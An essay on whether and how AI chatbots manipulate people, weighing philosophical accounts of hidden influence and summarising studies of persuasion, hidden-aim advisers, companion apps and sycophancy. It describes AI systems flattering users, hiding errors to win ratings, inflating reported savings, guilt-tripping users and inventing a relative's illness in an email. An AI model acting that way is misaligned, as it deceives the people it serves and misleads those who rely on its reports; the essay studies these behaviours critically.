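*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects to describing AI models as though they had beliefs and goals, since a model has no single identity and will play whatever role a prompt gives it. Carroll and colleagues can reply that they mean only a reliable pattern of behaviour. But the more they weaken the idea of intent, the less it helps Susser and colleagues, who require that somebody intend to *hide* an influence. A chatbot that flatters people may do just as well when they notice the flattery. The booking chatbot got good ratings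 only because users didn't find out about the error, so it comes much closer to meeting that requirement.

### Function instead of intention

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) proposes dropping the requirement that manipulators intend to manipulate. He had earlier described manipulators as careless about whether their methods show people what reasons they have, and he now calls this carelessness indifference. The idea applies easily to people who use automated tools. For example, some A/B testing software automatically installs the winning version of a web page. If that version contains a dark pattern, the site's owner has manipulated customers through indifference, without meaning to trick them.

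When the system itself seems to be the manipulator, Klenk defines manipulation by functions rather than by aims. The function of a video site's "watch next" button is to keep people watching. On his view, the button is manipulative to the extent that its function isn't to show people reasons to watch. In Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, he adds that a website's design can have a function that no person or group intended.

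Biology has many functions of this sort. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and the males that try to mate with them carry off their pollen. No one designed the orchid to fool wasps, but it has its shape and scent because wasps were fooled.

Klenk admits that his view might make every generative AI system manipulative. A chatbot trained on user approval gives the correct train time because users approve of correct answers. If its function is to win approval, even giving the train time seems manipulative. He suggests comparing what the system said with what it would have said if its aim had been to show this user her reasons. The train time would be the same, but a chatbot with that aim would have told the woman about the failed booking.

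The comparison works when we know what a good answer looks like, but is much harder to apply when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. It also can't show whether a bad reason came from indifference or error, because even a chatbot built with great care to give people good reasons will sometimes give some bad ones.

Pepp and colleagues propose a narrower condition. An influence is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and exists partly because it does so. They describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months when he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, with whom he used to drink, and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him, because her effect on him doesn't explain why she looks the way she does. The Instagram algorithm is manipulative on this account, since it shows extremist videos partly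 because people keep watching them against their better judgement.

Under this condition, the train times aren't manipulative, but the booking chatbot may not be either, because the woman did think about the weather before she stayed at home. Susser and colleagues could keep the second part of the condition and, in place of the first, require that the influence be hidden. A system would then manipulate someone if it influenced her in a hidden way, and did so partly because hidden influence had worked. The booking chatbot meets the revised condition, but the sunshine doesn't.

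A drawback of the amendment is that one objection to manipulation no longer applies in every case. An advertiser who secretly influences a decision becomes a kind of second author of it, because he acts for reasons of his own. If the chatbot has no reasons, the woman can't object that her decision had a second author. She can still object that a system adapted to people's reactions steered her choice, and that she had no chance to take this into account.

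### Calling it another kind of harm

One could also say that machines never manipulate anyone and that the booking chatbot is a faulty product. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer may have to pay, but nobody thinks the car betrayed the driver. This view avoids doubtful claims about what chatbots intend, and it directs attention to the company that can fix the fault.

The comparison with a faulty product fails when the "fault" makes money. Suppose a salesman talks customers into buying things just after they have had bad news. His employer then replaces him with a chatbot that has learned from sales figures to say the same things at the same moments. It would be strange to say that the salesman manipulated customers but the chatbot is merely faulty, especially if sales have risen. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that what AI produces should meet stricter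 standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Anyone who agrees will not want to excuse the chatbot because it has no intentions.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates the question of who manipulates from that of who is manipulated. He argues that if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, there would be just as much wrong with Othello's belief that his wife had betrayed him. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense", which means that a person could be manipulated even if nobody had manipulated her.

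This view depends on the sense in which an injustice must explain a person's action. If a thief steals a man's phone and he buys a new one, an injustice explains the purchase, but the thief hasn't manipulated him into buying it. In the booking case, the injustice would presumably be that the woman wasn't told about the error when she was entitled to know. That is plausible and doesn't require anyone to have planned the deception, but it does require an account of what chatbots, or the companies behind them, owe their users.

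### Four ways to recommend a paid plan

Sam has lost his job and uses a free chatbot to write applications. One evening it recommends that he pay for a monthly plan. Consider four versions of the story:

- **Reasons.** The chatbot tells Sam that he has reached the free limit three times this week, that its maker's paid plan has no limit, and what it costs.
- **Commission.** The plan belongs to a separate CV-writing service, which pays the chatbot's maker for each new customer. The chatbot gives Sam true reasons to sign up. Its maker has instructed it to favour this service and not to mention the payment.
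- **Distress.** The maker has set the chatbot to offer its own plan when a user sounds upset. Sam gets the offer just after he mentions his fifth rejection.
- **Training.** The maker trained the chatbot on ratings and new subscriptions. The chatbot has learned to make the offer after bad news, and nobody at the company knows.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Indifference (Klenk) | Bypassing reason, without intention (Pepp and colleagues) |
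|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | No | No, if the message is there to show Sam his reasons | No |
| Commission | Yes | Yes, if the payment explains the recommendation | Unclear, since Sam weighs true reasons |
| Distress | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the timing works by getting round his judgement |
| Training | No, because nobody intends it | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

In the commission case, the CV service might be the best one for Sam, and the chatbot might have recommended it even without the commission. Klenk would then have no reason to call the recommendation manipulative. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulative, because the company deliberately hid a fact that Sam would have wanted to consider. Their verdict is better, since people who ask for advice usually want to know whether the adviser is being paid.

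The last two conversations could be identical. Sam would have the same complaint in both, that the chatbot made its offer when he was least able to judge it and that he didn't know why. The company is more to blame in the distress case, because it chose the timing. The original hidden-influence account explains this difference in blame but not Sam's complaint.

On the amended account, the training case is manipulation if the offers succeed partly because users don't know how they are timed. The company could test this by telling some users that the chatbot tends to offer the plan when people sound upset. If far fewer of them subscribed than other users, the training had probably rewarded an influence that works better when users don't know about it.

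### What remains hidden when users know it is an AI

Sam knows he is talking to an AI system, but he doesn't know what instructions the company has given it, who pays for its recommendations, what its training rewarded or what it has inferred about his mood. Carroll and colleagues ask which facts of this kind a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert, and doubt that one answer fits every context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their "full awareness or understanding". Taken literally, this description covers nearly every chatbot meant to influence people, since hardly any users fully understand the chatbot they are using.

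A better test, drawn from Susser and colleagues' discussion of cigarette warnings, is whether people are right about what an influence is for. Sam doesn't need to know that the company has told its chatbot to be polite, but he does need to know about the commission, because he reasonably assumes that nobody is paying for the advice.

Mistakes about what a chatbot's training rewarded are harder to correct. If the chatbot praises Sam's plan to start a business, he may take this as a sign that the plan is good. He would be wrong to do so if training had rewarded agreement regardless of the plan's quality. Telling him that he is talking to an AI doesn't correct this mistake, and may make it worse if he thinks that a machine has nothing to gain by flattering him.

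A company can disclose its chatbot's instructions and sponsors, but it can't disclose a tendency the chatbot picked up in training until someone discovers it. Smith and colleagues built an interface that labels manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation. In a pilot study, one participant said the labels clarified "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". In the main experiment, with 488 people, those who saw such labels moved 78 per cent less towards the view the chatbot was promoting. But the researchers had given the chatbot its hidden objective, so the result doesn't show that such labels would reveal an objective nobody had chosen.

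### Agents that buy and write for their users

Some AI systems now act for people as well as advising them. These personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases.

Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to buy her a suitcase, and it chooses one from a shop that secretly pays the agent's maker. She never decided which suitcase to buy, so nobody influenced that decision. The hidden-influence account could apply to her earlier decision to let the agent shop for her, if the maker led her to think it served only her. But the simpler complaint is disloyalty. A human agent who secretly takes a commission wrongs his client even if he buys her an excellent suitcase.

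If the agent shows her three suitcases and lets her choose, she makes the decision, but the way the agent picked the three is a hidden influence on it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system that hides options from someone who relies on it may have coercive power over her. But this is closer to manipulation, as with the manager's fake gun, because the woman is mistaken about her options.

An agent can also serve its user badly when no one pays a commission. If its training depends on her ratings, and she knows about its work mainly from its own reports, it may learn to write pleasing reports. It might claim to have saved her $40 by comparing what she paid with a price that no shop was charging. This is the same behaviour as the booking chatbot's, except that the agent has also spent her money.

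In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They point out that an agent may combine a model, tools and add-ons from several companies, and that a person supervising it may see only the final result. The maker of a shopping add-on could therefore take a commission without the user or the company running the agent knowing. Somebody would have intended that hidden influence, but it would be hard to find out who. There might also be unfairness that nobody intended, as in their example of a financial agent that treats poorer customers worse because its designers told it to maximise efficiency.

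Agents also influence people who never chose to use them. Suppose a tenant tells his agent to get his rent reduced and lets it send emails without showing them to him. The agent has learned that landlords often agree when they hear of some misfortune, so it falsely writes that the tenant's mother is ill, and the landlord lowers the rent. Neither the tenant nor the company intended to deceive anyone. But if the tenant wanted the reduction and didn't care how the agent got it, he has acted manipulatively on Klenk's account.

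## What studies show about AI influence on users

Klenk and Hancock asked for evidence that online influence costs people their autonomy. Researchers have since run many experiments in which chatbots change people's minds, but a changed mind is not enough, because good teachers change minds too. To support the claim that hidden influence undermines autonomy, a study would have to establish that:

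1. The influence changed what people chose or believed, compared with similar people who didn't encounter it.
2. People were unaware of the influence, or wrong about its purpose.
3. Once they learned of it, they no longer endorsed their choice or the reasons that had moved them.

On the hidden-influence account, manipulation doesn't have to change a person's choice. But experimenters can rarely see how someone reached a decision, so a difference in choices between groups is usually their best sign that an influence worked.

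Researchers can't easily measure whether people are unaware of an AI system's influence. People may know they are talking to an AI system and still misunderstand its purpose. Asking whether the chatbot seemed manipulative may make participants suspicious, but if researchers don't ask, they miss anyone who noticed and kept quiet.

People who resent being influenced may still endorse the choice they made. A man whose sister secretly arranged advice about his loan may be furious with her and still be glad he didn't sign. Because resentment is easy to confuse with rejecting the choice, researchers should reveal the influence, let people choose again, and ask whether they stand by their reasons.

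The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy much as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do. Yet it lists seven representative experiments and mentions whether people were aware of the influence for only one. In another of these experiments, 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Showing people good evidence against a conspiracy theory seems unlikely to have damaged their autonomy.

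### Political arguments from a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

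Talking to a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Models that followed it moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. More elaborate techniques, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than telling the model only to be persuasive.

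Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the listener's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Powerful persuasion therefore doesn't require the resources of a leading AI company.

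Personalisation added very little. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. On average this raised the effect by 0.43 points, and no method raised it by more than 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the wider evidence as mixed, with some studies finding gains of about 3 points and others almost none.

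These results are evidence against the common assumption that a system can persuade people more easily when it has more information about them. They are less of a problem for Susser and colleagues, who worry about the targeting of people's weaknesses. Data on someone's age and party doesn't show whether she has just had bad news, and even if a model had that information, a political argument may be a poor way to exploit it.

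The more persuasive models were usually less accurate. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker, tested against professionals, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points and produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of which were inaccurate.

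The false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When told to make information up, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, people are persuaded by a large number of apparently relevant facts, and models get more of them wrong when they produce so many.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account would class a chatbot that openly argues for a policy with true facts as persuading people rather than manipulating them. They count deception as manipulation only when someone means to hide something, and these errors look more like a careless campaigner's mistakes than lies. A party that had read the study and still used the most persuasive settings would be harder to excuse.

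The verdict also depends on whether people knew the model was arguing for one side. Someone who thinks a chatbot is impartial won't discount its facts as she would a campaigner's. The consent form said the study might involve talking to an AI model, and after several minutes of one-sided argument, many people probably guessed that it was trying to persuade them. But Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how many did, so their experiments show that opinions changed, but not whether people understood what was changing them.

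The researchers also didn't report whether people endorsed their new opinions once they knew about the model's instructions. But they debriefed participants at the end, and when they contacted some of them a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. If the debriefing explained the instructions, these people kept part of their new opinion after learning where it came from. That would fit persuasion, although people can also keep an opinion because they have forgotten its source.

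### Advisers with a hidden aim

In a smaller experiment, the chatbot's aim was secret. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to imagine shopping, for instance for a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario came with four options: one that suited the person's needs and three that would do some harm. Among the harmful products, one didn't exist, one was over budget, and one looked cheap but required a subscription.

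Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. One manipulative chatbot had instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. It would score 100 points if it succeeded and none if the user preferred the best option. A second manipulative chatbot had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

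In the shopping scenarios, people who talked to a manipulative chatbot switched to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases. For the neutral chatbot, the rate is 28 per cent in the paper's results section but 36 per cent in its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42 per cent with the manipulative chatbot and about 13 per cent with the neutral one. Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of tactics made no overall difference, so anyone who can write a one-line instruction could probably build a chatbot like this.

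Most people didn't mention anything wrong, and between 76 and 87 per cent of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot found it helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 13 per cent of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had no list of tactics, and 29 per cent did when it had one. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent did in either group. The researchers didn't ask about motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. Although the chatbot with the list aroused more suspicion in the shopping scenarios, it steered people just as well as the one without it.

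Sabour and colleagues therefore have good evidence that participants' choices changed and some evidence that they were unaware of the influence, but report nothing on endorsement. Afterwards they told everyone about the hidden aim and the best options, but they don't report asking people to choose again. Participants were also choosing for invented people. Someone who picked the wrong tracker lost no money and didn't have to wear it, so participants may have been easier to steer than real buyers. Choosing a tracker that exceeds the stated budget is clearly a mistake, but it is more debatable whether venting after a quarrel is a bad choice.

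*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) adapted Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's three marks of a manipulative practice. In the experiment, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or trust companies with their data. For some participants, the model had a hidden aim that would harm them, such as getting them to value overwork. For others, the hidden aim was benevolent, and for a control group there was none. Some versions of the model also used a detailed profile of the participant.

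People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. This is a better indication of the chatbot's influence than the average change in belief, which was about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That average counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to a model with no hidden aim. The median change was close to zero.

Shen and colleagues then checked whether existing methods of detecting manipulative language could predict how far people's beliefs would move. Of the nine scores they tried, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably linked to belief change, and only weakly. Google DeepMind found something similar in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which tested its model with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when instructed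 to manipulate them, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulative practices from successful manipulation, which is useful in practice. An investigator who finds guilt trips and flattery in a chatbot's transcripts has evidence of how the chatbot behaved, but knows little about how it affected users. A conversation that looks harmless may also have changed someone's mind a great deal.

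Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had been, but they don't report the answers. After revealing the hidden aim, they asked whether it was morally wrong, but not whether participants stood by their new beliefs. That question would have been most interesting for participants whose chatbot had secretly tried to help them, because on the autonomy view they lost something too. If most of them had been content to keep their new beliefs, that would suggest the loss was small.

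### Warning people in time

Smith and colleagues come closest to measuring all three things. They tested labels that expose a chatbot's tactics. People who saw no labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who saw them. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it shows the effect of the labels but not how far people would have moved after talking to an honest chatbot.

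Before the researchers revealed the hidden aim, people without labels rated the chatbot's good intentions at 5.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 among people with labels, so most of those without labels probably didn't realise what the chatbot was doing. People's confidence in their opinions rose by about 11 points in both groups, which means that feeling sure of an opinion wasn't a sign of having noticed the chatbot's influence.

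The researchers then revealed the aim and asked again whether people planned to act on the advice. Among those who had seen no labels, the average rating fell from 4.2 to 3.6 out of 7. This is indirect evidence about endorsement, and it supports the autonomy view only modestly. People thought less of the advice once they knew its purpose, but on average they didn't reject it. The researchers didn't ask them to rate their beliefs again, so we don't know whether the 15 points would also have shrunk.

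By this stage both groups knew about the hidden aim, but the people who had seen labels were still less inclined to follow the advice, at 2.8 out of 7. It seems to matter when people find out, which fits Susser and colleagues' claim that someone who knows about an influence can weigh it among her reasons. A person who learns of it later has to reconsider a conclusion she has already reached, and she may not remember which of the chatbot's remarks led her there.

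The result has other explanations, however. Participants who read a label saying that a chatbot may be manipulative can guess what the researchers expect, and some may have reported less change for that reason. And because every chatbot in the study had a harmful aim, we can't tell whether the labels helped people distinguish bad advice from good or just made them distrust all of it. If they rejected all of it, they weren't weighing their reasons any better than if they had accepted all of it.

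The labels would also be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory, because they relied on the chatbot's plan, in which it noted the tactic it was about to use. Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two human annotators agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found that warnings didn't help people resist the influence of biased AI writing suggestions. In their study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about a public question while an AI system suggested ways to continue their sentences that favoured one side. The questions included whether to abolish the death penalty and whether to let felons vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

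In a survey afterwards, people's attitudes had moved towards the system's position, and most were unaware of the bias. The researchers also tried telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

This experiment gives strong evidence that people's attitudes changed and that they were unaware of the influence. Telling them about it afterwards partly tested whether they endorsed the change, and their new attitudes stayed the same. They may have endorsed those attitudes, but they may also have been unable to separate the system's contribution from their own, because they had accepted its phrases as part of an essay they were writing themselves. If a hidden influence can be called a second author of someone's decision, the description is almost literal here, and asking the person for her considered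 opinion may not undo the effect.

Smith and colleagues' labels may have worked better because they highlighted a specific phrase and identified the tactic and its possible aim, whereas a general warning to be careful leaves people to work out what to discount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that labelling content as AI-generated hasn't proved effective against manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. But an adviser that keeps pushing is easier to resist than a helpful suggestion in a text box, so the difference in results may have little to do with the warnings.

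### Companion apps and flattery

All these experiments paid or asked people to keep talking to a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there than manipulation by people. Reaching people with a message often costs more than writing it. People also have more to lose from a mistake in real life than in a survey, and they hear from other sources. These obstacles are much smaller for an app that people open every day because they like talking to it.

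Tens of millions of people use AI companions, which are chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. In roughly four cases out of ten, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had something to show them. Some companions role-played physically restraining the user.

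The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies produced up to fourteen times as much further engagement as an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The same replies made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it.

These experiments measured a real change in behaviour, so in that respect they are stronger than studies of imaginary purchases. They also show that people often notice the pressure and respond to it anyway. A companion that says it will be lonely is guilt-tripping its user, as Mike did his daughter over her trip to New York, and on the hidden-influence account an open guilt trip is not manipulation. A companion that promises to show users something comes closer to manipulation if it has nothing to show and the promise serves only to keep them in the app.

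The evidence on whether users endorse this influence is indirect but suggestive. Someone who stays in a conversation out of anger, and then wants to delete the app, probably doesn't endorse having stayed. She has perhaps lost only a few minutes of her evening, but it would matter far more if this happened every evening, or to a lonely user who had come to depend on the companion. OpenAI reports signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. The report describes the evidence as mixed on whether companions make people lonelier.

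Sycophancy is more pleasant than guilt-tripping and harder to notice. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven language models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses more highly and trusted the model more.

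This is good evidence that flattery changes what people intend to do, and their trust suggests that they didn't discount it. The evidence doesn't show whether they would stand by their position if they learned how readily the model agrees with people. That is particularly hard to find out because flattery usually confirms something the user already believes, so she can honestly say that the opinion is her own, even though she has lost the chance to hear an objection. Researchers could test this by showing her the model's reply to the other person in the quarrel, which takes that person's side, and then asking whether she still thinks she was right.

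### Asking the chatbot to decide

Even without any steering, some users ask the chatbot to decide for them. In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated analysis to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, lead her to make value judgements that weren't really hers, or get her to act against her values.

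Researchers found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though more often when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some of these, the chatbot passed a firm moral judgement on someone described only by the user. In others, it wrote an entire personal message, which the user apparently sent word for word. The proportion of worrying conversations rose over time.

Users gave these conversations higher ratings than others, which suggests that approval isn't a reliable sign that autonomy is intact. But where users seemed to have acted on a judgement or message that wasn't really theirs, the ratings were lower, and some users said they regretted what they had done. The lower ratings and regret are the closest thing to evidence of people disowning their choices in ordinary use, but this evidence is limited because the researchers saw only the conversations. They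 measured the *potential* for harm, and they couldn't know what a user would have done without the chatbot or what she thought of her choice a month later.

The influence on these users was not necessarily hidden, either. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) mention two ways a chatbot can threaten someone's autonomy. It can end up making the person's decisions, or it can shape them without the person's knowledge. Only the second is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her sister and does what it tells her has let it decide, but she knows where the answer came from.

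Her case is closer to the worry of Frischmann and Selinger, who think people may hand over so much of their thinking that they become less able to do it. Handing over a single decision needn't reduce anyone's autonomy. People have always asked friends, priests and lawyers what to do, and it can be sensible to let someone else draft a difficult letter. Relying on others becomes a problem if the woman can no longer work out on her own what she thinks about her sister.

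Some evidence suggests that people lose skills they hand over to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians who had used AI for three months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In a survey of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a critical thinking questionnaire, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. In an experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

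The study of clinicians is the most convincing of these because it looked at what they could do after a period of using AI. But spotting tumours is a technical skill, and a doctor who relies on a machine for it can still decide for herself how to treat her patients. A more direct test of AI's effect on autonomy would measure whether people who take their quarrels to a chatbot for a year become worse at settling them without it.

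The table lists what the main studies measured.

| What people encountered | Did it change choices or beliefs? | Were they unaware of the influence? | Did they endorse the result once told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political arguments from a chatbot | Yes, opinions | No figures | Not measured directly, but part of the change lasted a month |
| Shopping and emotional advice with a hidden aim | Yes, imaginary choices | Partly measured, from unprompted comments | Not reported |
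| Everyday advice with a hidden aim | Yes, beliefs | Measured, but not reported | Not measured |
| Hidden aims, with or without labels | Labels reduced the change in beliefs | Partly measured, from ratings of trust | Partly measured, from plans to follow the advice |
| Biased writing suggestions | Yes, attitudes | Yes, for the majority | Partly measured, and attitudes did not move back |
| Companions that resist a goodbye | Yes, behaviour | Often not, since people noticed the pressure | Partly measured, from wishes to stop using the app |
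| Flattering advice | Yes, intentions | Partly measured, from ratings of trust | Not measured |
| Ordinary conversations with Claude | No comparison group | Not measured | Partly measured, from ratings and regrets |

Researchers could test in one experiment whether hidden influence changes people's choices, whether people notice it, and whether they stand by their choices after learning about it. They could give people real money to buy a suitcase and assign each person an AI adviser that is independent, openly sponsored by a shop, or secretly sponsored by the same shop. After the purchase, they would ask everyone what the adviser had been trying to do, then reveal any sponsorship and offer a free exchange. If buyers with a secretly sponsored adviser chose the shop's suitcase more often than the others, didn't suspect the sponsorship, and exchanged the suitcase more often once they knew,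 hidden influence would have led them to a choice they didn't stand by. If they mostly kept the suitcase, they could still object to the secrecy, but it would be harder to argue that the choice wasn't their own.

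## A right against manipulation and how to protect it

If people have a right against manipulation, a company owes it to each customer not to manipulate her, even when manipulating her would produce slightly more good overall. If manipulation were only a harm, the company could weigh it against its customers' convenience or the good it hopes to do.

A comparison with trespass helps explain why people might have such a right. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines someone who lets himself into a stranger's house while she is out, naps on sheets he brought, and leaves no trace. She loses nothing, but he has wronged her, because she has the right to decide who uses her house. The brother who told his sister to stay out of his finances has a similar complaint about her secret help. A baker who loses customers to a better shop has no such complaint, because he never had a right to decide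 where they bought their bread.

The comparison with a house is imperfect because people influence one another all the time, with no walls to mark a boundary. A right against every unnoticed influence would be absurd, so the right would have to be limited to influence that someone deliberately hides from a person entitled to take it into account.

Friends, companies and governments would all owe this duty. In *Deciding for Oneself* (2023), Sunstein says that the moral prohibition should bind officials and regulators too. But a duty not to manipulate doesn't help when a chatbot has learned to steer people covertly without anyone intending it. The company would also need a duty to test its chatbot and correct any problems it finds. It is even harder to say who must protect Frischmann and Selinger's two freedoms, because a school, an insurer and an app maker may each contribute only a little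 to the surroundings that shape someone.

People should be able to waive the right, since its purpose is to let them decide. Poker players waive it when they sit down to play, as does a smoker who asks a hypnotist to use whatever method works. But they know roughly what they are agreeing to, and they can stop. A sentence about "personalised engagement" on page 40 of an app's terms is not a waiver, because the company knows hardly anyone will read it.

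The right need not be absolute. An interrogator may manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But suppose a supermarket's app secretly steers a million customers towards slightly healthier dinners. If manipulation were only a harm, the supermarket could argue that each customer gained a little more than she lost, but a right against manipulation would also require it to explain why it couldn't simply ask them.

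### Sunstein's proposal

In *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein (2022) argues that Kantians and welfarists should both accept a moral right not to be manipulated. Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, should accept it because manipulators usually know less about a person's life than she does. He is more cautious about a legal right, noting that the law doesn't prohibit lies as such, or even cruelty.

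*Why we need a right not to be manipulated*, a 2025 essay in the Guardian, proposes that the law begin with the worst cases, in which people unknowingly commit themselves to terms they would have refused. It calls for a ban on hidden fees, and on billing people under terms they never actively accepted, unless they clearly would have accepted them. The essay compares the new right to the right to privacy, which the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed in 1890 without being sure what it included.

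Sunstein describes the worst manipulation as theft, because it takes people's money and attention without their consent. That description fits a free trial that quietly becomes a subscription, but not the girl with the face cream, who knew the price and got what she paid for. Sunstein says his legal right rests on personal autonomy, but in practice it would mostly protect people's money and time. It would do little for a voter whom a campaign had secretly steered, and Sunstein thinks lawmakers should be careful about extending it to politics.

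Courts in the United States have blocked even narrow rules. Sunstein praises a 2024 rule that would have required airlines to disclose baggage and cancellation fees up front, but a federal appeals court suspended it before it took effect. In 2025 another appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that would have made subscriptions easier to cancel, because the agency had skipped a required step.

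Posner (2015) argues in *The law, economics, and psychology of manipulation* that the common law, which judges have built up case by case, already contains a principle against manipulation. For instance, judges set aside a will if someone used undue influence over the person who made it. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and people who don't know that a company has influenced them won't sue it.

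In *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, the psychologist Eldar Shafir (2015) objects to the ideal behind the right. He holds that people can't avoid being manipulated, and that well-meaning officials who respect autonomy too much leave them "at the mercy of those less well-intentioned". He would regulate the worst practices and be more willing to manipulate people for good ends. If a casino uses every trick it knows and the health ministry only prints leaflets, the casino will probably influence people more. But the ministry can also restrict the casino's tricks or run a frightening campaign whose purpose everyone understands, and a right against hidden influence would allow both. Shafir's argument is stronger where the ministry can do neither.

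### Freedom of thought

Human rights law already protects freedom of thought, and governments may not restrict what people think in private, even in an emergency. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then its special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that this freedom includes protection from the "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. A good argument for this is that freedom of speech and the vote are worth much less if others may secretly shape what people say and how they vote. The law should therefore protect how people form their thoughts as well as how they express them.

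This right is hard to apply to manipulation because it is absolute. If it covered all hidden influence, an interrogator could not legally trick a terrorist, and a badly labelled advertisement would breach a right as strict as the one against torture. Courts would therefore have to reserve it for extreme cases, such as forcing drugs on a prisoner to change his beliefs, and it would do little to limit manipulation in online advertising.

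The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects "mental integrity" alongside physical integrity. This right is probably more flexible. Touching people without their consent can be unlawful even if it doesn't injure them, and manipulating them might be treated the same way. The right gives governments a reason to regulate manipulation, but a court would still have to decide which influences count as intrusions, since people talk and advertise to one another all day without asking for consent.

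### Vagueness and free speech

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), Sunstein warns that a legal right could be vague and too broad. A law is vague if people can't tell in advance what it forbids. A designer told not to use "hidden influence" wouldn't know whether she could choose a calming colour for the checkout page. A law is too broad if it catches harmless conduct, such as a man hiding his nerves from a woman he hopes to impress.

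Lawmakers can avoid vagueness by listing banned practices, such as fake countdown clocks. Companies then know what to avoid, but they can invent practices that aren't on the list. EU consumer law therefore combines a blacklist with a general ban on unfair practices. Some vagueness is tolerable, since courts have long applied general standards such as negligence, but it matters more when the fines are large.

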